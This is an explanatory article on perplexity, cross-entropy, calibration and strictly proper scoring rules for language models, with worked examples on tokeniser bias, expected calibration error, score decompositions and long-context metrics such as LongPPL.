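# Perplexity, calibration and the move to accuracy-scored evaluation of language models

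## What perplexity measures and what calibration means

A language model is a program that takes the opening of a passage and computes a probability for each piece of text that might come next. A chatbot produces its replies by drawing from these probabilities one piece at a time. Perplexity, a measure that language modelling adopted from speech recognition, depends only on how much probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and real frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, claims given a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. Most published evaluations of language models now count how many answers the model gets right and report neither perplexity nor calibration.

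### Tokens and the probability of a text

Before a model processes a text, a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or, in some designs, a single byte. The tokeniser's vocabulary, the fixed list of possible tokens, often has tens of thousands of entries. In next-token prediction, the model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs, for every entry in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These probabilities sum to one.

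Next-token predictions are enough to give a whole text a probability, because the chain rule of probability lets one multiply them together:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and the model can compute these probabilities without generating any text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a single pass through an existing text yields the model's prediction at every position, so an evaluator can read off the probability of each token that came next.

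### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The product of several hundred small probabilities is unmanageably tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The cross-entropy of a model on a text, also known as its log loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that occurred:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

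Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

perplexity = exp(cross-entropy)

With base-2 logarithms, the cross-entropy is in bits and the perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy. The choice of base does not change the perplexity.

Suppose a tokeniser cuts "The rain has stopped" into four tokens, and a model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Minus log₂ of the probability |
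|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| rain | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| has | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| stopped | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the second column, 1/16,384. The third column adds up to 14 bits, so the cross-entropy is 14/4 = 3.5 bits per token and the perplexity is 2 to the power 3.5, or about 11.3. A model that could spread its probability evenly over 11.3 tokens at every step would get the same score. The reciprocal of perplexity, here about one in eleven, is not the share of tokens the model would guess correctly. For example, if one outcome has a 90% chance and the other 10%, a forecaster who gives exactly those probabilities has a perplexity of about 1.38. The reciprocal is 0.72, but guessing the more likely outcome is right 90% of the time.

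Evaluators compute perplexity on text kept out of the training data, because a model can reach very low perplexity on passages it has memorised. The test set in *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, consists of 18,523 held-out documents from sources such as web crawls, books, Reddit, code and Wikipedia.

### Comparing models with different tokenisers

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens there are. Suppose a second model's tokeniser cuts "stopped" in two, so that the sentence above becomes five tokens, and the model gives the whole sentence the same probability as before, 1/16,384. The total is still 14 bits, but the average is now 2.8 bits per token and the perplexity falls from 11.3 to about 7.0. The second model looks much better, even though both models gave the same words the same probability. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) warns of this bias, in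 which token-level perplexity puts tokenisers with shorter sequences at a disadvantage.

The usual correction divides by something that belongs to the text. Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, based their conversion between units on the observation that the amount of information in a test set does not depend on how one segments it. Bits per byte is the total number of bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters:

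bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

"The rain has stopped" takes up 20 bytes, counting the spaces. Both models therefore score 14/20 = 0.7 bits per byte.

Bits per byte gives equal scores to equal predictions, but it compares models together with their tokenisers. It is therefore not quite independent of the tokeniser, although many papers say it is. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this on untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure should rank them equal. On English web text, however, models with vocabularies of around 24,000 tokens scored best. This happens because common tokenisers build their vocabularies from data and turn frequent strings into single tokens, which improves the score on ordinary text before the model has had any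 training.

Two perplexities may not be comparable even when the models use the same tokeniser. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so evaluators split long documents into chunks. If the chunks do not overlap, the model must predict the first tokens of each one with almost no context. Overlapping chunks reduce this problem but require more computation. Biderman and colleagues' evaluation software uses chunks that do not overlap, which somewhat favours models that can take in more text at once.

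### Calibration

The standard illustration of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid imagined a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day for a very long time. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days he gives a 30% chance, about 80% of the days he gives an 80% chance, and so on for every probability he states. His calibration curve plots the observed frequency of rain against the stated probability, and if he is perfectly calibrated, it lies on the diagonal.

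A single forecast cannot pass or fail this test. Rain after a 30% forecast is not evidence of bad calibration, because it should rain after three in ten such forecasts. Dawid also pointed out that the test requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, so nobody has to know, or even believe in, a "true" probability of rain on a given day. That is convenient for language, where the true probability of the next word would be hard to specify.

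Machine-learning researchers usually apply the concept of calibration to the answer a model selects. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, an answer given with confidence p has probability p of being correct. If such a classifier gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct.

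Real confidences rarely repeat exactly, so one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A graph of the result is a reliability diagram. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

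ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented model that has answered 200 questions:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
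| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 80 | 0.95 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model's average confidence is 0.95 but its accuracy is 0.80.

The ECE depends partly on the bins. If all 200 answers were in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.69 and the accuracy 0.60, giving an ECE of 0.09. This is lower because the slight underconfidence in the second bin would cancel some of the overconfidence elsewhere. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), an early source for the measure, fixed the number of bins at ten, but the number varies in later work. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, calls the quantity "estimated" calibration error because it always comes from a finite sample.

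### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and tell people almost nothing. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day. Where it rains on one day in five, he says 20% each morning, which matches the frequency of rain over the years, but nobody can tell from his forecast whether to take an umbrella today. Similarly, the model in the table could attach a confidence of 0.60 to every answer. Its ECE would drop from 0.10 to zero and its accuracy would stay at 60%, but users would lose what help the confidence scores gave them in telling good answers from bad ones.

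Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared a small image-recognition network designed in 1998 with a much deeper one from 2016. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

### Where a language model's confidence appears

Evaluators have measured a language model's confidence in at least three ways, because a model has no single equivalent of the probability a weather forecaster announces. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and answers "Canberra", which its tokeniser splits into two tokens.

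The probabilities of those tokens are one source. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. Longer answers nearly always have lower products, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is about 0.85 and equals one divided by the answer's perplexity. The choice between the two changes the result regardless of whether the model is calibrated. A deeper difficulty is that the probability applies to one exact string, while a different wording, such as "It's Canberra", would be just as correct.

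A second method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten sampled answers are "Canberra", the confidence is 0.7. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition that a confident model should produce stable answers. Agreement does not guarantee correctness, since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. The method works without access to token probabilities, which is useful because, as Biderman and colleagues note, many commercial services do not reveal them.

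Verbalised confidence is a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 95% sure". It is generated like any other text and need not match the token probabilities or the agreement among samples, which ordinary users don't see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in what it writes, or the reverse.

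Researchers disagree about which source of confidence is best calibrated. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one group found verbalised confidence better than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probabilities better on less common questions, and a third found agreement among samples better than verbalised confidence. The paper itself found that the best-calibrated source can change with the details of the measurement, even when the answers are the same. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete without the source of the confidence.

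### From base model to chat model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that this stage still uses the next-token objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses people's rankings of alternative responses. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and training adjusts the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. A chat model is a post-trained model that answers users in conversation.

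These stages matter because developers train base models by minimising cross-entropy, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states the common view that this objective "naturally promotes calibration", at least where the training data represent the task well. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory that predicts calibration only for models trained with cross-entropy. The paper finds no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, although its theory does not rule it out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write, "Training optimizes what we measure, and we (generally) do not measure calibration." They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model releases.

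One could argue from this that judging language models by perplexity pushed researchers towards models with calibrated probabilities. On this account, the pressure disappeared without anyone deciding to give it up when accuracy, which doesn't reward calibration, became the main score. The claim is plausible, but it requires that perplexity put substantial pressure on the kinds of confidence users rely on, and that the change of metric, rather than changes in training during the same years, removed that pressure. The second requirement looks harder to meet, because developers still train base models by minimising cross-entropy, whatever scores they publish.

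## Why the log score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a forecaster who knows this has to announce a probability. Whether announcing 70% gets the best expected score depends on the scoring rule, the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) recounts that researchers first thought of scores as payments that would get human experts to state their judgements as probabilities. Bröcker adds that the scoring is the same whether a person or a machine produces the forecast.

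The linear score is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happens, so it is p if the event occurs and 1 − p if it does not. Honest forecasts do not maximize this score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 can expect to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by announcing 0.7, 0.66 by announcing 0.9, and 0.70 by announcing certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the linear score as an example of a rule that has intuitive appeal but encourages exaggeration.

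### Proper and strictly proper scores

Write q for the probabilities the forecaster believes, p for the probabilities reported, and S(p, i) for the score if outcome i occurs. The forecaster expects to earn

S(p, q) = Σ qᵢ S(p, i)

A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper, but it gives forecasters no reason to be honest. Accuracy is also proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, and credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

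The log score pays ln p, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. It is never positive, so it is easier to work with the loss, −ln p, whose average is the cross-entropy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Here are the expected losses for the 70% event, with the perplexity that each report would produce over a long run of such events:

| Reported probability | Loss if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss (nats) | Perplexity |
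|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 1.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 | 4.01 |

Honest forecasts get better log scores on average, though not on every event. Suppose an event happens in seven cases out of ten, and one forecaster honestly says 0.7 while another exaggerates and says 0.9. The exaggerator scores 0.25 nats better in each of the seven cases where the event happens, but 1.10 nats worse in each of the other three. Over all ten cases, the exaggerator gains about 1.76 nats and loses about 3.30.

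To reward honest probabilities, perplexity has to average the log losses before taking the exponential. If an evaluator instead averaged the perplexities of individual events, each equal to 1/p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, the best report for a 70% event would be about 0.60. Standard perplexity avoids this problem because it ranks models on a fixed text in the same order as cross-entropy does.

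### The proof for the log score

The table covers one event and four reports. To show that the honest report wins for any set of outcomes, one splits the expected loss in two by adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ:

expected loss = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The first sum on the right is the Shannon entropy of q, which measures how unpredictable the event is and does not depend on the report p. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, the only part the forecaster can change. We still need to show that this divergence is never negative and is zero only for the honest report.

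That follows from a fact about logarithms: ln x is never greater than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1. Put x = pᵢ/qᵢ and sum over the outcomes that can occur:

Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ ≤ 0

The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. Equality requires pᵢ = qᵢ for every outcome, so the log score is strictly proper.

For the 70% event, an honest forecaster's expected log loss is the entropy, 0.611 nats. Reporting 0.9 adds a divergence of 0.154 nats, and reporting 0.99 adds 0.778. Perplexity is the exponential of the expected loss, so these sums become products. Reporting 0.9 gives a perplexity of 2.15, which is 1.84 (from the unpredictability of the event) times 1.17 (from misreporting its probability). Reporting 0.99 gives 4.01, which is 1.84 times 2.18.

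### Other strictly proper scores

The log score is one of infinitely many proper scores. McCarthy characterised the proper scores for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Savage made proper scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of the characterisation. For a yes-or-no event, the characterisation is easy to picture.

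Let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports q, and plot it as a curve. If the score is proper, someone who reports p when the truth is q expects to earn the height, at q, of the line that touches the curve at p:

S(p, q) = G(p) + (q − p) G′(p)

For the log score, the curve's value at q = 0.7 is −0.611, while its tangent at 0.9 has a value of −0.765 there. These are the honest and exaggerated results from the table with the sign reversed. A curve that bends upwards everywhere lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the honest report always scores higher. Conversely, every bounded curve of this shape generates a strictly proper score, and a parabola generates the Brier score.

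Every strictly proper score makes the honest probability the best report, but different scores penalize other reports by different amounts. If the honest probability is 0.7, raising the report from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the log score's penalty by about five, from 0.154 to 0.778. The Brier penalty, which is the squared distance from 0.7, only about doubles, from 0.040 to 0.084. A representation due to Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery also set out, explains the difference. It treats a proper score as a weighted collection of decisions. In each decision, someone acts if the probability exceeds a threshold c, such as taking an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 30%. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.5.

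The log score penalizes forecasters especially heavily when they are nearly certain and wrong, and the loss is infinite if something happens that they had called impossible. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, note that critics have objected to this severity and to the score's sensitivity to small changes in the forecast.

### Locality

Despite the criticism, language modelling uses the log score almost exclusively. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the score's locality, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Computing the log score of "stopped" after "The rain has" requires only the probability of "stopped". The Brier score for many outcomes also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability, because it sums squared differences over every outcome.

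With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is the only proper score that is local, apart from versions that rescale it or add a fixed amount for each outcome. In *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011) credit Bernardo with the result that a local loss is proper only if it has the form a(x) − λ ln p(x), where λ is positive and a(x) depends on the outcome x but not on the forecast.

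In outline, the argument assumes a smooth loss f(p), with the same f for every outcome. At the report with the lowest expected loss, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected loss unchanged, so qᵢ f′(pᵢ) is the same for all outcomes. Propriety puts this minimum at p = q, so qᵢ f′(qᵢ) must also be the same for all outcomes. With three or more outcomes, fixing one probability still leaves another free to vary, so q f′(q) must be constant, and only a logarithm satisfies that. With two outcomes, each probability determines the other, so the condition is weaker and the Brier score also meets it.

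Locality matters because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. A Brier score for a whole sequence would require summing the squared probabilities of all of them, whereas the log score requires only the probability of the sequence that occurred.

Scoring each token separately avoids this obstacle, because a model already computes its whole distribution over the vocabulary at every step. Shao and colleagues used token-by-token Brier and spherical scores (the spherical score is also strictly proper) to train translation and summarisation models and to fine-tune two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They report that changing the loss alone substantially improved the generated text. The argument for strict propriety still holds at each step, because a model that has every next-token distribution right also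 has the distribution over whole texts right. Locality is therefore very convenient for language modelling, but training on a strictly proper score does not require it.

Although the log score is local, it still constrains the probabilities of the other tokens. Dawid and colleagues point out that computing it requires probabilities that sum to one, not just relative weights. A model can give "stopped" more probability only by taking it from the other tokens, such as "started" and "been", and its score is then worse whenever one of those comes next.

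Whether a score should be local, counting only the probability near the true value, is a separate question. Bernardo argued that it should be when judging a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) favours local scores but concedes that the definition of locality alone does not settle the question. If two language models give "stopped" the same probability and the text continues with that word, they get the same log score for that token, even if one put its remaining probability on "ended" and "ceased" and the other put it on nonsense. The second model does worse only in the long run, when "ended" and "ceased" turn up in other texts.

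### What a single score combines

The proof compared each report with the true probability of the event, but calibration concerns all the occasions on which a forecaster gave the same forecast. Bröcker connects the two with a decomposition that holds for every strictly proper score. The Brier score version is well known in meteorology and goes back to a 1973 paper by Allan Murphy. DeGroot and Fienberg generalised it in 1982 to any proper score for yes-or-no events, and Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes.

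Take all the occasions on which the forecaster reported p, and let π be the frequency of the event among them. By the same split as in the proof, the average loss on those occasions is the entropy of π plus the divergence from p to π. The divergence is zero if the forecaster is calibrated at p. Averaging over all forecasts, and comparing each π with the overall frequency of the event, gives

expected loss = uncertainty − resolution + calibration term

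Uncertainty is the entropy of the event's overall frequency, which no forecaster can change. Resolution is the average divergence between that overall frequency and the frequencies that followed each forecast, so it is large when the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is not. The calibration term, which Bröcker calls reliability, is the average divergence between the forecasts and the frequencies that followed them.

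Suppose that the 70% is an overall frequency. On half of the occasions, the "clear" ones, the event has a 90% chance, and on the other half, the "murky" ones, it has a 50% chance. Four forecasters then get these results:

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration term | Expected loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 1.84 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.765 | 2.15 |
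| 0.9 if clear, 0.5 if murky | 0.611 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.509 | 1.66 |
| 0.99 if clear, 0.5 if murky | 0.611 | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.581 | 1.79 |

The last forecaster is overconfident but has a better perplexity than the first, who is perfectly calibrated. Knowing which occasions are clear lowers the loss by 0.102 nats, and overconfidence adds back only 0.072. If the overconfident forecaster said 0.999 on clear occasions, the loss would rise to 0.692 and the order would reverse. Bröcker makes the general point that when forecasts are unreliable, we can't tell in advance how a score will rank two forecasters, even if one has all the information the other has, because poor calibration may outweigh better resolution or the other way round.

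Perplexity therefore includes a penalty for miscalibration but does not show how large it is. The uncertainty term is the entropy of the overall token frequencies, and resolution measures how much the preceding text helps predict the next token. A new model with lower perplexity than an old one may use the context better, be better calibrated, or have improved in one respect by more than it got worse in the other. To separate the terms, an evaluator has to group predictions and count outcomes, as for a reliability diagram. This requires some simplification, because a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens hardly ever recurs exactly.

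### Calibration short of the optimum

Strict propriety guarantees that a model with the lowest possible cross-entropy is calibrated, because it would give every token its true probability. No language model comes near that minimum, so the guarantee does not directly apply to real models.

Finding the best model of a limited kind does not guarantee calibration either. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. The answer is always no if the input is below −1, always yes if it is above 1, and equally likely to be yes or no in between. The best-fitting curve rises through the middle region, so it predicts a range of probabilities where the real frequency is always 50%. Logistic regression can also produce a flat prediction of 0.5 for every input,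 which would be perfectly calibrated. Minimising the cross-entropy favours the sloped curve instead, because the slope gains more in resolution than it loses in calibration.

In the counterexample, a simple correction to the predictions would lower the loss, but the method cannot express it. Two arguments start from the opposite case, where the model could have made the correction during training.

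Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a single correction. Take the set A of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let P be the total probability that the model gives to A, and Q the share of real training text that falls in A. Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that everything sums to one again. The cross-entropy becomes

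loss(s) = loss(1) − Q ln s + ln(sP + 1 − P)

and its derivative at s = 1 is P − Q. The size of this slope, |P − Q|, is the paper's measure of miscalibration, δ.

If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 but only 70% of real text falls in A, the slope is 0.2, so a small reduction in s lowers the loss. The best value of s is about 0.26, which lowers the model's probability for A to 0.7 and saves 0.154 nats, the same amount that reporting the honest probability saved in the single-event example. As long as δ is above zero, some small change lowers the loss, so the model is not at a local minimum, however far it is from the best possible model.

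Kalai and colleagues assume a finite set of possible texts, a model flexible enough to approximate the rescaling, and training that reaches something like a local minimum. The conclusion is modest because δ tests calibration at one threshold, which they acknowledge is a weaker test than the expected calibration error. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

Błasiok and colleagues show that, for a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction based on the prediction alone, such as replacing every 0.9 with 0.7, lowers its expected loss. If the event happens 90% of the time when the model predicts 0.9, then 0.9 is already the best prediction for those cases. If it happens 70% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the loss. A forecaster who always predicts 0.7 passes this test if the event happens 70% of the time overall,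 although someone who could tell when the event was more or less likely would have a lower loss.

Real models are at best approximately calibrated, and a neural network cannot easily make arbitrary, jumpy corrections. The main theorem therefore allows only smooth ones, in which the adjustments to two predictions may differ by no more than the predictions themselves do. The largest reduction in loss that a smooth correction can achieve is the post-processing gap. Miscalibration is measured here by the smooth calibration error, a relative of the ECE that does not depend on bins. For squared loss,

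(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

A model that always assigns 0.9 to the 70% event has a smooth calibration error of 0.2 and a gap of 0.04, exactly the lower limit. A similar result holds for cross-entropy if the correction acts on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which a network computes for a yes-or-no prediction before converting them to a probability. In that case, the smooth calibration error is at most the square root of half the gap. For example, if smooth corrections could reduce cross-entropy by at most 0.02 nats, the error could not exceed 0.1.

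These inequalities are theorems, but they apply to yes-or-no predictions and to the expected loss over the population of cases, not the loss on the training sample. The claim that deep networks have a small gap is a conjecture. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a few extra layers could make any smooth correction, so developers of a leading model would probably already have made such an easy improvement. They prove a version of this for an idealised procedure that minimises squared loss plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. If a smooth correction adds at most one unit, the resulting model has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. Ordinary training may or may not resemble that procedure.

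The distinction between sample and population may also explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident despite cross-entropy training. Developers trained networks of that generation to fit small datasets perfectly, and a network that gets every training example right can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, even if its loss on new images rises. Large language models often train on most of their text only once, so Błasiok and colleagues think it is reasonable to treat their training loss as the population loss.

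The argument from simple corrections applies to single predictions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends it, under further assumptions, to the meaning of whole answers. The argument also applies only to the mixture of text on which the loss is low, taken as a whole. A model could be overconfident about medicine and underconfident about sport, with the errors cancelling in the total, unless it could tell the two subjects apart and had learned to correct each one.

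## How much calibration a low perplexity guarantees

A model can have low perplexity without having honest probabilities, even though honest probabilities minimise expected perplexity. In the example of the clear and murky occasions, the overconfident forecaster had a lower perplexity (1.79) than the calibrated forecaster who knew less (1.84).

Low perplexity puts some limit on miscalibration. A perfect model's cross-entropy equals the entropy of the text, the part that nobody could predict from the preceding words. The calibration term cannot be larger than the gap between a model's cross-entropy and this floor. If the gap is 0.05 nats per token, or about 5% in perplexity, Pinsker's inequality limits the expected calibration error for the model's most likely token to about 0.16. This limit is loose, and we can't calculate it in practice because nobody knows the entropy of real text. A model's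 cross-entropy gives only an upper bound on that entropy.

### Dilution

Perplexity averages over every token, while users often care about only a few of them. Suppose one token in a 100-token paragraph carries the answer to a question and the rest is ordinary prose. If the answer token has a 70% chance of being right and the model gives it 0.9, the expected loss on that token is 0.154 nats higher than a calibrated 0.7 would give. The average loss over the paragraph rises by 0.154/100, or about 0.0015 nats, which raises perplexity by about 0.15%, for example from 10 to 10.015. Another model with a perfectly calibrated answer token would lose this advantage if its loss were 0.0016 nats higher on each of the other 99 tokens.

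Dilution does less harm in training than in evaluation. The best probability for the answer token is still 0.7, and a model that corrects its own probability to that value without getting worse at anything else lowers its loss. But an evaluator who sees only the two perplexities cannot tell which model is overconfident about the answer.

Research on long documents confirms that average perplexity can hide how well a model predicts a few important tokens, although this research concerns accuracy, not calibration. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could find a number in a long text and repeat it. Most of the reply is a stock phrase that follows from the wording of the question. For the two models they examined, perplexity on the number's tokens tracked accuracy closely as the text got longer, but perplexity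 on the other tokens had almost no relation to it. In government reports, giving the model the whole preceding text instead of only a short stretch raised the log probability by more than 2 for fewer than 10% of tokens.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared three models built for long inputs. They measured each model's log loss on books, then gave it 3,200 lines pairing people with the names of their cats and asked for one of the names. The model with the lowest log loss, 1.878 nats, found the right name 6.5% of the time, while a model with a loss of 2.002 found it 48.5% of the time. An ordinary LLaMA 2 model, which could use only the previous 4,000 tokens, had a loss of 1.935, lower than two of the three long-input models. Part of that advantage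 comes from the method, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. LLaMA 2 had nearly 4,000 tokens of context at almost every position, whereas the other models started each chunk with none.

Three models is a small sample, and other evidence is more favorable to perplexity. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), later work extended the context window of a single LLaMA 2 model by several methods and found that perplexity on long reports correlated with performance on long-document tasks. Perplexity may therefore be better for comparing closely related models than unrelated ones. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity rose sharply once a text exceeded the length a model could handle, but was less sensitive to declines in performance within that length.

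Fang and colleagues' solution, LongPPL, computes perplexity only on key tokens. A reference model selects the tokens that become much more likely with the long context, excluding any that remain very unlikely even then. Across the models they tested, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a long-document benchmark. LongPPL is less useful elsewhere. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found correlations of about 0.6 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity on short reasoning texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skipped texts with fewer than ten key tokens because the estimates were often unstable.

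LongPPL is also not strictly proper, because it selects tokens based on what came next. Suppose a document makes "Paris" the next word with probability 0.7, and one of many other cities otherwise. The reference model gives "Paris" 0.7 with the full document and 0.05 without it, and gives each other city very little either way. LongPPL then counts this position when the word is "Paris" and ignores it when the word is another city. A model that gave "Paris" probability 1 would get the best possible score here, even though another city comes next three times in ten. Scoring only the important tokens removes the dilution, but it rewards calibration only if the evaluator chooses those tokens without looking at the outcome.

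### When log loss and accuracy part ways

Image classification provides an older example of the effects of selecting models by accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on small photographs in 100 categories. After 250 passes through the training images, they cut the size of the training steps, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. During the rest of training, the test log loss rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They wrote that the network had gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

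Guo and colleagues trained the network to minimise log loss throughout, but a developer who kept the version with the best validation loss would have ended up with a different network from one who kept the version with the best validation accuracy. The choice of metric can therefore affect calibration even if the training objective stays the same, as the claim about the move away from perplexity requires. Guo and colleagues also found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy.

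Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established causes, and language models that see most of their text only once are less prone to this problem. Still, the result shows that held-out log loss can detect a problem that accuracy misses.

### Text the model writes itself

Evaluators compute perplexity by having a model predict each token of a human-written text from the tokens before it. When the model generates a long reply, it predicts from its own earlier tokens instead. If its distribution matched human writing exactly, its own text would be as unpredictable to it, on average, as human text is. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared the two by measuring the entropy of models' predictions during generation and expressing it on the same scale as perplexity. GPT-2, then a leading model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on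 test text, but the figure for its own long generations was 61.2. The figure also rose for the other three models they tested, and the smallest increase was from 28.1 to 34.7.

A low perplexity does little to prevent this. Braverman and colleagues give a worst case in which a model imitates human text perfectly except for a small chance of switching, permanently, to words drawn at random. If the chance is one in 1,000 at each token, the defect adds at most about 0.001 nats per token to the log loss on human text, so perplexity rises by no more than about 0.1%. In a generated text of 1,000 tokens, however, the model has a 63% chance of switching, and on average more than a third of the tokens are random. The evaluator hardly notices the defect because the test text was written by people, who never make the switch. More generally, Braverman and colleagues' bound on the gap between a model's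 entropy and its log loss grows with the square root of the text's length.

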